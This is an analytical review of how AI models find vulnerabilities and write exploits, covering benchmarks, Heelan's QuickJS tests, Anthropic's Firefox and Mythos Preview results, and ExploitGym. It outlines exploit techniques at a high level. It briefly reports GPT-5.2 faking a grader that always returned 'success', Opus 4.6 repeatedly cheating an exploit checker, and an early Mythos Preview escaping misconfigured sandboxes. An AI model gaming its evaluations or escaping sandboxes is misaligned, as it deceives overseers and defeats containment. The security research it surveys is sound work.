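After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers saw hints that language models might be good at finding vulnerabilities. But *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) says the results on real software never quite lived up to the hype. That began to change in late 2024. In most of the best-known results, though, researchers counted a crash or a correct bug report as success and did not ask the model for an exploit.

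### Bugs found by reading code

Unlike a fuzzer, which tests a program without understanding it, a language model can read the source code and the history of earlier fixes. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, used this ability to look for variants of known bugs. Google Project Zero (2024) gave an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro recent changes to the database engine SQLite and asked it to find related problems that the developers had missed. Attackers often find new bugs this way, and a known change gives the model a specific starting point.

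The agent found a bug in SQLite much like the one in FFmpeg, in which a program treats a special marker as an ordinary number. SQLite numbers columns from zero and uses −1 for a row's ID. One function didn't handle −1 and could write before the start of an array on the stack. The agent's first test failed because it needed a component that wasn't installed. Its second test used an available feature, and the program stopped at an assertion.

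The success was that crash, which an assertion triggered in a debug build. Ordinary builds lack the assertion, so the write would instead corrupt part of a pointer that the program is about to use. The team thought an attacker could probably exploit this, but reported the bug without building an exploit. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

The team then ran a fuzzer for 150 CPU-hours, and it didn't find the bug. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage. The fuzzer was a general-purpose one that handles database queries poorly, and the main fuzzing setups for SQLite either left out the feature or used an older version of the function. The team thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as the model.

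In May 2025, Heelan ran a simpler test, in which OpenAI's o3 received source code and instructions but no tools, so it could not run anything. The code came from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, where Heelan had already found a use-after-free by hand. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found that bug in 8 of 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

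Given about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known bug only once in 100 runs, but another of its reports described a bug that was new to Heelan. Two network connections can share one session. If one of them logs off, the kernel frees the user's record while the other connection may still be using it. Heelan also learned from the report that a fix he had proposed earlier was inadequate. He had suggested clearing the pointer right after freeing the record, but the logoff code already did so, and another connection could still use the pointer in the brief interval between the two steps.

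Success here meant a correct written report, and Heelan estimated one useful report for about every 50 that were not. o3's output also included the claim that the bug could lead to arbitrary kernel code execution. The experiment didn't test that claim, and the bug is a kernel race, which is usually hard to exploit reliably.

### A contest and a benchmark that stopped at the crash

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, succeeded the Cyber Grand Challenge but did not include exploitation. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that a system earned one or two points for an input that made a program misbehave, typically by crashing, and three to six for a patch. The organisers based the scores on how much work each result would save a developer. Three teams had an "exploit agent", but its job was to trigger the bug once another agent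 had worked out how to reach the faulty code.

In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credit. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities planted in real open-source programs and patched 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The share of planted bugs found rose from 37% to 86% in a year. Training data is unlikely to explain this, because the organisers had written most of the planted bugs by hand.

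The language models' contribution to this success is harder to determine because five of the seven teams combined them with fuzzers. The models wrote small programs that generated inputs for the fuzzers, and the fuzzers varied the inputs that came close to triggering the bug, in the hope that one would trigger it. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, but the ranking is a poor guide to skill because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether the systems kept running.

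The 1,507 memory bugs in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) all came from OSS-Fuzz. An agent received the unpatched source code and a short description of the bug, and had to write an input that triggered it. The input counted if it set off a sanitizer in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. Without the second condition, an agent could have passed by triggering some other bug.

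Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 17.9% of the time. On a sample of 300 bugs, GPT-5 succeeded 22.0% of the time when allowed to reason at length, compared with 7.7% with minimal reasoning. About two-thirds of the bugs had a known triggering input longer than 100 bytes, and on those the two models that Wang, Shi and colleagues examined succeeded only about 10% of the time. A long input often means that the program must parse a complicated file format before it reaches the faulty code.

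The agents' failed attempts included 759 inputs that crashed the patched versions, and these led the researchers to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 then searched 431 projects without any bug descriptions and found 25 more.

By late 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of *CyberGym*, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Wang, Shi and colleagues had left exploitation out of it for future work, because measuring exploitation requires finer checks than whether a program crashed. The benchmark's successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers finding, triggering and patching 920 bugs, so the attacker's side still ends with a proof of concept rather than a working exploit.

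### Exploit-writing tests in 2025

Two papers from 2025 tested whether models could write exploits, though for far easier targets than a browser. For *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin and colleagues took five teaching labs in software security and rewrote the code so that a model couldn't repeat a published solution. Another language model guided each model through the work. None of the models produced a working exploit for any lab, though GPT-4o came closest, typically making only one or two errors per attempt. Refusals don't explain the failures, because the models often cooperated, although Llama 3 did so less than the rest.

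*PwnGPT* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used 19 challenges from capture-the-flag contests, where players attack small programs written for the purpose. Ten of the programs had stack overflows, and only two required a heap exploit. Twelve had non-executable memory as their only built-in defence. The researchers tested four skills separately.

| Skill | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the file type and defences | 19 | 19 |
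| Locating the vulnerability | 14 | 17 |
| Planning the steps of the exploit | 9 | 14 |
| Writing code for the planned exploit | 17 | 15 |

Planning was the weakest skill for both models, even though experts had picked out the relevant facts for that test. GPT-4o could write code for most of its plans, but many of the plans were wrong. None of the four models tested could plan either heap exploit. Peng and colleagues concluded that models do not truly understand how computers manage memory, but two challenges are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

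The researchers also built a scaffold, PwnGPT, which extracted the important code, asked the model for an exploit in a fixed format, ran it and returned any errors. With it, o1-preview solved 11 of the 19 challenges instead of 5, and GPT-4o solved 7 instead of 4. The challenges and their solutions came from public collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training. This may partly explain why these scores are so much higher than the zero on the rewritten labs.

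### QuickJS under growing sets of defences

The first strong sign of change came in January 2026, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026). Heelan gave agents running on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day use-after-free bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An Opus 4.5 agent had found the bug. The agents got a bug report, an input that triggered the bug, the source code and ordinary debugging tools, but no advice on how to write exploits.

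In the tests described in *Anamnesis*, Heelan's technical write-up, ASLR and non-executable memory were always on. Heelan normally ran ten agents per model on each task, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). One added defence made a table of library addresses read-only, so that an attacker could not redirect the program's calls by overwriting it.

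| Defences beyond ASLR and non-executable memory | Goal | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | Open a shell | Solved | Solved |
| Read-only address table | Open a shell | Solved | Solved |
| Read-only table, CFI | Open a shell | Solved | Solved |
| Read-only table, CFI, shadow stack | Open a shell | Solved | Solved |
| Read-only table, CFI, shadow stack, sandbox | Write a file | Not run | Solved |
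| Read-only table, sandbox | Contact a server and write a file | Solved | Solved |
| The same, with no memory offsets fixed in advance | Contact a server and write a file | Failed | Solved |

The agents wrote more than 40 exploits and solved most of the tasks in under an hour. The fastest exploit took GPT-5.2 about half an hour and 6 million tokens. A full 30-million-token run of Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

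The fifth task was the hardest. The sandbox stopped QuickJS from starting other programs, and Heelan had removed the interpreter's built-in file functions. Writing a file takes several function calls, which attackers usually chain together with return-oriented programming, but the shadow stack blocks that. Heelan raised the limit to 60 million tokens and ran four GPT-5.2 agents in parallel. After just over three hours and 50 million tokens, one of them found another way to make the program call seven library functions in a row. That run cost about $50, and all four cost about $150 in total. Heelan had never seen the method written down, but thought professionals might know it.

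The exploits used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers usually do, and none broke a defence in a new, general way. For example, the CFI checked only forward edges, so several exploits overwrote return addresses. When Heelan added the shadow stack, the agents switched to methods that left return addresses alone. The bug also let the attacker choose both where in the freed memory to write and what to write there, which made it easier to exploit.

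A program, rather than the model, decided whether an exploit worked. For the shell tasks, it ran the exploit and tried to open a network connection through the resulting shell. QuickJS scripts can't open one themselves, so a connection proved that the shell existed. The check for fixed offsets was weaker, because it relied on Opus 4.5 to judge the exploit by reading it. In one run, GPT-5.2 installed a fake version of the client software for Opus 4.5 that always returned "success".

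QuickJS has about 74,000 lines of code. According to Heelan, the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times larger and more complex. QuickJS also has no JIT compiler to make its memory layout harder to predict, and nothing like the V8 heap sandbox. The sandbox in the hardest task let the program write files, so GPT-5.2 could reach its goal without escaping it, unlike an attacker inside a browser's renderer.

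Heelan nevertheless expected exploit writing to become "industrialised", with groups limited by the number of tokens they could buy rather than the number of hackers they employed. An agent can search for an exploit on its own computer, check each attempt automatically and use the result later. One mistake while breaking into a live network, by contrast, can alert the defenders and end the attack. Heelan urged AI companies to spend very large numbers of tokens on hard targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and to publish the results even if they produced no exploits.

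### Opus 4.6 and Firefox

Anthropic published a much smaller test of this kind on 6 March 2026. Its researchers first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. The model did well, but those vulnerabilities might have been in its training data, so the researchers switched to looking for new ones in the current version.

Researchers used Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in Firefox, starting with its JavaScript engine. After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free, which three researchers confirmed. By the time they had sent it to Mozilla, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser's code. Mozilla asked them to send all the crashes in bulk, even those that might not matter for security. Over two weeks, the project covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 reports.

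These included 22 vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high severity. That is equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Mozilla's ratings make this stronger evidence than Anthropic's claims alone. Most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148.

*Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers then gave Opus 4.6 the bugs they had reported and asked for exploits. The target was a stripped-down command-line version of the JavaScript engine, roughly equivalent to a Firefox content process without its sandbox. An exploit had to read a secret file and copy its contents into a new one, neither of which a script should be able to do there. A separate program checked the result on a fresh copy of the engine, and the researchers had to strengthen this check several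 times because the model kept finding ways to cheat.

Opus 4.6 exploited two of the bugs in about 350 attempts, with varied hints about which code to look at. Both exploits worked only in the test environment, from which the researchers had removed the browser's sandbox and some other protections. The attempts cost about $4,000 in total. Ben Asher and colleagues estimated that finding a vulnerability cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

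The exploit they analysed used a type confusion in the part of the engine that runs WebAssembly. The engine could mistake an object reference for a number, which revealed the object's address, or a number for an object reference, which let the attacker point the engine at a false object. The model used these mistakes to read and write arbitrary memory, and then to execute code. It had planned these stages at the start, while working on a different bug, and kept to the plan when it changed bugs.

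This bug may have been unusually easy to exploit, because it gave the attacker good primitives without requiring careful heap arrangement or a second bug. Five other Claude models still failed the same test, including Opus 4.5, which had exploited QuickJS with CFI and a shadow stack switched on. The two tests used different bugs and hints, but the results suggest that success against a small interpreter was a poor predictor of success against a browser engine, even one without its sandbox.

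### Why finding came first

Part of the gap between finding bugs and exploiting them comes from what people chose to measure. Big Sleep, the AI Cyber Challenge and *CyberGym* didn't require exploits, so they don't show that the models couldn't write them. The evidence for a real difference in ability comes from tests that did require exploits. The Firefox work is the best of these because the same model both found the bugs and tried to exploit them.

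A model that searches 6,000 files for bugs can also miss most of them and still have plenty to report, whereas an exploit writer has to work with the bug at hand, and many bugs are too weak to exploit.

A crash also gives a bug finder immediate, clear evidence that an input has worked. Google Project Zero noticed that the Big Sleep agent was vague about what it was looking for until SQLite crashed, and that the agent explained the bug precisely only after that. A crash is weaker feedback for an exploit writer, because failed exploits usually crash the program too. The whole approach could be wrong, or one number could be slightly off.

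A proof of concept can be imprecise because any bad memory access will set off a sanitizer, but a single wrong byte can make an exploit fail. GPT-4o therefore scored zero even though it made only one or two errors per attempt. The correct values also depend on the program's memory layout at runtime, which often can't be determined from the source code alone. The model has to experiment and then use the results correctly many steps later.

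Heelan's two experiments show the difference between finding bugs and exploiting them. To find the new kernel bug, o3 read about 100,000 tokens in each of 100 separate runs. Mistakes in one run didn't affect the others, and one good report was enough. For the hardest QuickJS exploit, GPT-5.2 had to sustain a single line of work for 50 million tokens.

Older systems based on symbolic execution or search needed people to divide an exploit into stages and supply a way to score each one. Opus 4.6 did both itself on Firefox. For example, to test whether it could read arbitrary memory, it made an object containing known values and checked that it could read them back. A model that can write its own tests doesn't have to rely on crashes for feedback, so it can build an exploit one primitive at a time.

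Ben Asher and colleagues thought the gap between finding and exploiting bugs was unlikely to last long. A month later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had exploited the same Firefox bugs far more often.

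## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in exploit writing, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access under an initiative called Project Glasswing. The initiative was meant to let them start securing important software before others had a similar model. In an assessment published the same day, Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to look for remote attacks overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

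### Firefox 147 without its sandbox

The clearest measurement comes from repeating the earlier experiment in which Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits in about 350 attempts. Anthropic describes the repeat in Mythos Preview's system card, a document that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Opus 4.6 had found crashes in Firefox 147 that fell into 50 categories. In each trial, Mythos Preview received these crashes, was told to start from one category, and had to work out which crashes could lead to an exploit. Anthropic ran five trials per category, for a total of 250.

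The goal was again to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials, or 72.4%. In 29 more it got only as far as register control, meaning the engine crashed with a value the model had chosen in one of the processor's registers. Registers are the slots that hold the values the processor is working on.

As in the earlier test, the target was only Firefox's JavaScript engine in a command-line shell, without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences. Mozilla had also fixed the bugs in Firefox 148. Each of the 181 exploits would have been at most the first stage of an attack on the full browser.

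Nearly every successful trial used the same two bugs, whichever category it had started from, so the model did not write 181 different exploits. Anthropic therefore ran the test again without those two bugs. *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the system card's charts, gives the results as percentages of trials.

| Model | All bugs: full code execution | All bugs: at least partial control | Top two removed: full code execution | Top two removed: at least partial control |
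|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

The 72.4% measures how reliably the model picks out two good bugs and exploits them, not the share of Firefox crashes it can exploit. With those two bugs removed, it still got partial control most of the time but rarely achieved code execution. In all, it reached code execution through four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 found the bugs, and most of the 181 exploits repeat the same two attacks, although Schneier on Security describes "181 usable attacks" built from bugs that Mythos had found.

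Even so, the two models were given the same crashes and the same task, and the success rate rose from 0.8% to 72.4%. The gap was much smaller on *CyberGym*, which only requires a crash. In Anthropic's own runs, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Most of the improvement was in turning crashes into exploits. That depended partly on choosing the right bug, but the model also had to be able to exploit it. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when the two best bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that it had recognised those bugs as promising but wasted its trials failing to get primitives from them.

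The apparent size of the jump depends on the target. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at writing exploits by itself. Yet in Heelan's tests three months earlier, the older Opus 4.5 had exploited QuickJS with CFI and a shadow stack enabled. The older models could already write exploits for a small interpreter with an easily exploitable bug. Mythos Preview's advance in April was doing so repeatedly against a browser's engine.

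### Ten hijacks in patched programs

The model started from known crashes in the Firefox test, but in another of Anthropic's internal tests it also has to find the bug. This test covers about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from an ordinary crash up to full control-flow hijack, where the attacker decides which code runs next.

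Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced between 150 and 175 crashes at the first tier and about 100 at the second, but only one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the first two tiers and a handful at the third and fourth. It also hijacked ten different, fully patched programs.

Ten hijacks in 7,000 runs is a rate of one in 700, but fuzzers had been testing these programs for years, and neither of the earlier models achieved a hijack. A hijack is also not yet a finished exploit, because the attacker may still have to locate useful code and bypass any other defences that are on. Carlini and colleagues don't specify how Anthropic had built these programs.

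### A FreeBSD server with its defences missing

To search real software for vulnerabilities, Anthropic gave the model a machine with no internet connection, the program and its source code, and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated the files by how likely they were to contain bugs. Copies of the model then focused on one file each, starting with the highest rated, and another copy checked whether each reported bug was real and interesting.

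A thousand runs of this kind on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old bug that lets anyone crash a machine over the network. The bug makes the kernel write through a null pointer, so it gives the attacker no control of the machine.

On FreeBSD, a related system, the researchers also asked the model for exploits, to help them judge which bugs mattered. With no human help after the first request, the model spent several hours going through hundreds of files and returned a working exploit for a 17-year-old stack overflow in the server that shares files over a network. An attacker who could reach the server could use the exploit to take full control of the machine without logging in.

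The exploit faced few of the defences that usually stop a stack overflow. The function had no canary, because its buffer was an array of integers. FreeBSD also doesn't load its kernel at a random address, so the attacker could predict where useful code would be without an information leak. The model could go straight to return-oriented programming, a technique from 2007.

Two obstacles remained. The server drops requests without a valid session identifier, but the model found that the server reveals most of the information needed to work one out. The list of code fragments was over 1,000 bytes long and the overflow had room for only 200, so the model split the attack across six requests.

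An independent security company had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same bug with a person guiding it. The advance on this bug was that Mythos Preview did it without that guidance. FreeBSD's developers fixed the flaw, which has a public CVE number, so outsiders can check this case better than most of the others.

### Linux chains of two to four bugs

The Linux kernel uses KASLR, so one bug is rarely enough. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. In one, the first bug revealed where the kernel was in memory, the second revealed the contents of an important data structure, and the third wrote to a freed block. The model had filled the heap with copies of a chosen object so that the write would land on one of them.

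Most of those bugs had no fix yet, or only a very recent one, so Anthropic explained the method using older bugs. The researchers gave the model a list of 100 known memory-corruption vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, using other bugs as well where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

One success used the ipset bug, which lets an attacker set or clear single bits outside a list of network addresses. The model arranged memory so that a stray bit would fall in a page table, where the kernel records which memory a program may read and which it may change. The exploit couldn't read kernel memory to check the arrangement, so it used the bug itself as a test. It then changed the bit that controls write access to a protected page and altered the kernel's copy of a program that always runs with full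 rights. This data-only attack needs no kernel address, so neither KASLR nor CFI stops it.

The other published exploit began with a bug that reads one byte from a freed network buffer. By controlling what replaced the buffer, the model could read one byte at a time from addresses it chose, which was enough to defeat KASLR. But hardened kernels block the copying of most heap objects to ordinary programs, and an attacker would normally want to read those objects. The model instead read only kinds of memory that the check allows. One was the kernel stack, which contained the address of memory that the exploit controlled. A second bug, in the kernel's packet scheduler, then made the kernel call a function that gave the attacker full rights.

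The first exploit cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the second cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. RAND found that human specialists took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, but those specialists had to satisfy paying customers. Both exploits need a network administration privilege, and recompiling the kernel with different settings would probably break them.

Memorised training data could also explain the results, since all of these bugs were public. In a few cases the model did refer to published walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues don't think memorisation accounts for the results, because they saw the model write equally sophisticated exploits for new bugs, which they could not yet show.

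### Browser chains and human help

Carlini and colleagues state that Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in every major browser, and that one exploit combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. This is the most striking claim in the assessment and the hardest to examine, because they named no browser or version and gave no success rate. They left out these details because none of the browser bugs had a fix.

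Without human help, the model found ways to read and write memory in several browsers and combined them into an attack that coped with the unpredictable heap that a JIT compiler creates. People then worked with the model to make the attacks more serious. In one browser, they extended the attack so that an attacker's site could read data belonging to another site, such as a bank. In another, they added a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation, so that a user only had to visit a page for the attacker to be able to write to the operating system's kernel.

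The second of these is probably the four-bug chain, although the assessment doesn't link the two descriptions. It also doesn't specify how much the people contributed, which could range from a suggestion to continue to the whole plan for crossing the sandbox. The published account supports an autonomous first stage and a full chain that people and a model built together.

Carlini and colleagues say that the exploits they discuss worked on systems with all defences on. That can't include the Firefox test, which had no process sandbox, according to a footnote in the same assessment. For the browser chains, only Anthropic's own statement supports the claim.

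### What the model could not exploit

Even after several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had not exploited any of the Linux kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network. Such an exploit could have been far more dangerous than the local ones because the attacker would not need an account on the machine.

The successful local exploits suggest why the kernel's layered defences held against remote attacks. Both published examples depended on running a program on the target, which could claim and free memory in a careful order and see the result of each step before choosing the next. A remote attacker sending packets has much less influence over the kernel's heap and usually gets little information back. The model did take over a FreeBSD kernel across a network, but that exploit needed neither an address leak nor a way past a canary. The bugs also differ, so this isn't a controlled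 comparison, but the two results are consistent with KASLR and similar defences helping to block remote exploits.

The failure may not have lasted long. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) includes remote code execution on Linux with no action by the user, though a different, unreleased model achieved it.

Mythos Preview also failed to write a working exploit for a bug in a virtual-machine monitor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Cloud providers rely on it to keep customers apart. This monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but such software has to handle raw pointers somewhere to control the hardware, and the bug was in code that did this. It let a malicious virtual machine write outside a block of memory belonging to the host. An attacker could easily have used this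 to crash the monitor, and it might have served as part of a longer exploit chain.

The monitor was probably Firecracker, which Amazon develops. AWS (2026) thanked Anthropic for reporting an out-of-bounds write in it and said that no AWS service was affected. The bug is in a feature that is off by default. NIST's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) lists further conditions for running code on the host, such as a custom kernel in the virtual machine. If this is the same bug, skill alone would not have let the model run code on the host.

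Carlini and colleagues also considered the FFmpeg bug hard to exploit. According to the system card, an early version of the model broke out of sandboxes with known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes when outside testers tried it. It found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with current patches. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit might have changed some of them.

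### The dispute over the claims

Critics objected to how little outsiders could check. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card contains no count of zero-days, no list of CVE numbers and no false-positive rate. The section refers readers to the assessment for details. The assessment reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, and confidence in the findings rested on 198 reports that hired experts had reviewed. The experts' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of those reports.

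The evidence that the bugs are real is now stronger. Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard that by November 2 outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic pays the firms, and the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that the developers may never fix. But developers had fixed 629 of the reported bugs, and Mozilla separately fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox. These figures don't measure how many of the bugs Mythos Preview could exploit.

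Another objection is that the model was less special than Anthropic suggested. Schneier on Security reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, mentions a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that Aisle had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

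The strength of such a reproduction as evidence depends on what the smaller models were given. Spotting a flaw in a function that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it among hundreds of files. Anthropic partly agrees with the critics, since Carlini and colleagues wrote that the publicly available Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. They claimed a jump in exploitation, and describing the FreeBSD bug doesn't show that a smaller model can take over the server.

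*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reports that Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier models on two exploitation benchmarks built by academics. One of the benchmarks kept V8's inner sandbox on, which partly addresses complaints about the missing sandbox in the Firefox test.

The British government's AI Security Institute also saw an improvement, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already moving quickly. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stresses that, in the same tests, the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. The tests used hacking contests and simulated company networks, so they provide little evidence about new exploits for browsers or kernels.

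### Fifteen sealed envelopes

Anthropic expected people to ask for proof, so the April assessment includes 15 cryptographic hashes, each a short string computed from a document that describes a vulnerability or contains an exploit. Nobody can recover a document from its hash, or later substitute a different document without changing the hash. Publishing the hashes proves that Anthropic had certain files on April 7, but not that the files contain working exploits. Carlini and colleagues note that the files could even be empty.

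Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the bug to the software's maker. For bugs reported by April 7, the deadline was August 20 at the latest. A July 17 copy of the assessment still had only the hashes, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has replaced any since.

Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger of 7,349 hashes for bugs in open-source software, which is separate from the hashes in the April assessment and much larger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once a bug's disclosure period ends, readers can download the underlying document and check it against the hash. The ledger uses a longer type of hash than the April assessment, so nobody can match the two lists by comparing hashes, and outsiders can only compare descriptions of the bugs.

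| Commitments in April | Hashes | Similar results made public by November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine monitor bug | 1 | Out-of-bounds write in Firecracker |
| Privilege escalation on FreeBSD and Linux | 6 | One FreeBSD bug and two Linux bugs |
| Flaws in cryptography libraries | 3 | Several, including certificate bugs in Botan and wolfSSL |
| Linux logic bug that reveals a kernel address | 1 | None on the dashboard |
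| Browser exploit chains | 2 | Chrome and Safari chains by a later model |
| Phone lock screen bypass | 1 | Android bypass by a later model |
| Remote denial of service | 1 | Windows attack by a later model |

The privilege-escalation hashes match the dashboard closely, with a report and an exploit for each of three bugs, one in FreeBSD and two in Linux. The wolfSSL bug is also a good candidate for a match. In an update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic described a Mythos Preview exploit for it that forges certificates, which would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The exploit corrupts no memory, so ASLR, CFI and memory tagging would not stop it. All of these matches are guesses from short descriptions.

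Anthropic was slow to start publishing details of the bugs in the ledger. In June, Garrity found that it revealed only 27 fixed bugs, that ten others had passed the company's 90-day limit without details appearing, and that it didn't list the FreeBSD bug. By November it listed that bug and many more.

The two browser hashes matter most because they cover the claimed result that goes furthest beyond what earlier models had done. The Chrome and Safari chains that Anthropic published in October came from a different model after several more months of work, so they can't show what Mythos Preview had achieved by April. Publishing the files that match the two hashes would show what they contained, and running the exploits on the browser versions of the time would show whether they worked.

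## Benchmarks that keep the defences switched on, May 2026 onward

Outsiders could not check the browser exploits that Anthropic announced in April. In May 2026, academic researchers published two benchmarks, *ExploitGym* and *ExploitBench*, that test how well AI models write exploits for known, patched bugs. Defences such as ASLR and the V8 heap sandbox were switched on in at least some runs.

The field needed harder tests. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many older benchmarks, which hid a large gap in their ability to write exploits. On *CyberGym*, for example, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 81.8% for GPT-5.5, almost the same as Mythos Preview's 83%.

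### How ExploitGym works

*ExploitGym*, by Wang and colleagues, contains 898 bugs: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each bug, the agent gets a description, an input that triggers it, the source code and the compiled program. It has one two-hour attempt at each bug. It can install software, but network restrictions prevent it from searching the web for existing exploits.

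Every target contains a freshly generated secret. For ordinary programs and V8, only a small helper program with full rights can read the secret, so the agent has to make the target run that helper. In the kernel tests, the agent starts inside a sandbox on a virtual machine and has to gain full control of that machine.

The two AI judges that check whether an exploit used the intended bug disagreed on 19 of 313 runs, and people settled those cases.

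The agents ran with the companies' safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 could not run any commands in 88% of tasks and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic say that all the models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

### Which exploits survived

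Wang and colleagues turned on the defences only for tasks each model had already solved without them. The defences were stack canaries and ASLR for ordinary programs, ASLR and the heap sandbox for V8, and KASLR and a restriction on user namespaces for the kernel. User namespaces are a Linux feature that gives ordinary users some administrative powers, which lets them reach more kernel code.

| Model and target | Bugs | Exploited with defences off | Still exploited with defences on | Survival rate |
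|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 25 | 23% |
| Mythos Preview, V8 | 185 | 38 (21%) | 17 | 45% |
| Mythos Preview, Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 3 | 25% |
| **Mythos Preview, all** | 898 | 157 (17%) | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary programs | 520 | 71 (14%) | 10 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, V8 | 185 | 27 (15%) | 3 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5, Linux kernel | 193 | 22 (11%) | 8 | 36% |
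| **GPT-5.5, all** | 898 | 120 (13%) | 21 | 18% |

GPT-5.4 went from 54 exploits to 3. Four weaker models had 38 exploits between them with defences off and none with defences on.

The two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, each exploited about the same share of bugs in V8 as in ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, but that impression comes partly from the raw counts, because the benchmark has nearly three times as many bugs in ordinary programs. The kernel was harder for both models, and GPT-5.5 did better on it than Mythos Preview whether defences were on or off.

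Mythos Preview's lead on V8 grew from 38 against 27 with the heap sandbox off to 17 against 3 with it on. The agents that escaped the sandbox used methods that researchers had already published. Each test used a version of V8 from before the bug was fixed, so some of those methods may no longer work in current Chrome.

The survival rates don't measure how many exploits the defences stopped, because a model may fail at a task it has solved before. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts at each of 100 bugs. It would exploit about 50 the first time and, if it tried those 50 again with nothing changed, about 25. That is a survival rate of 50% without any added defence. To separate chance from the effect of the defences, Wang and colleagues would have had to repeat the successful tasks with the defences off as well.

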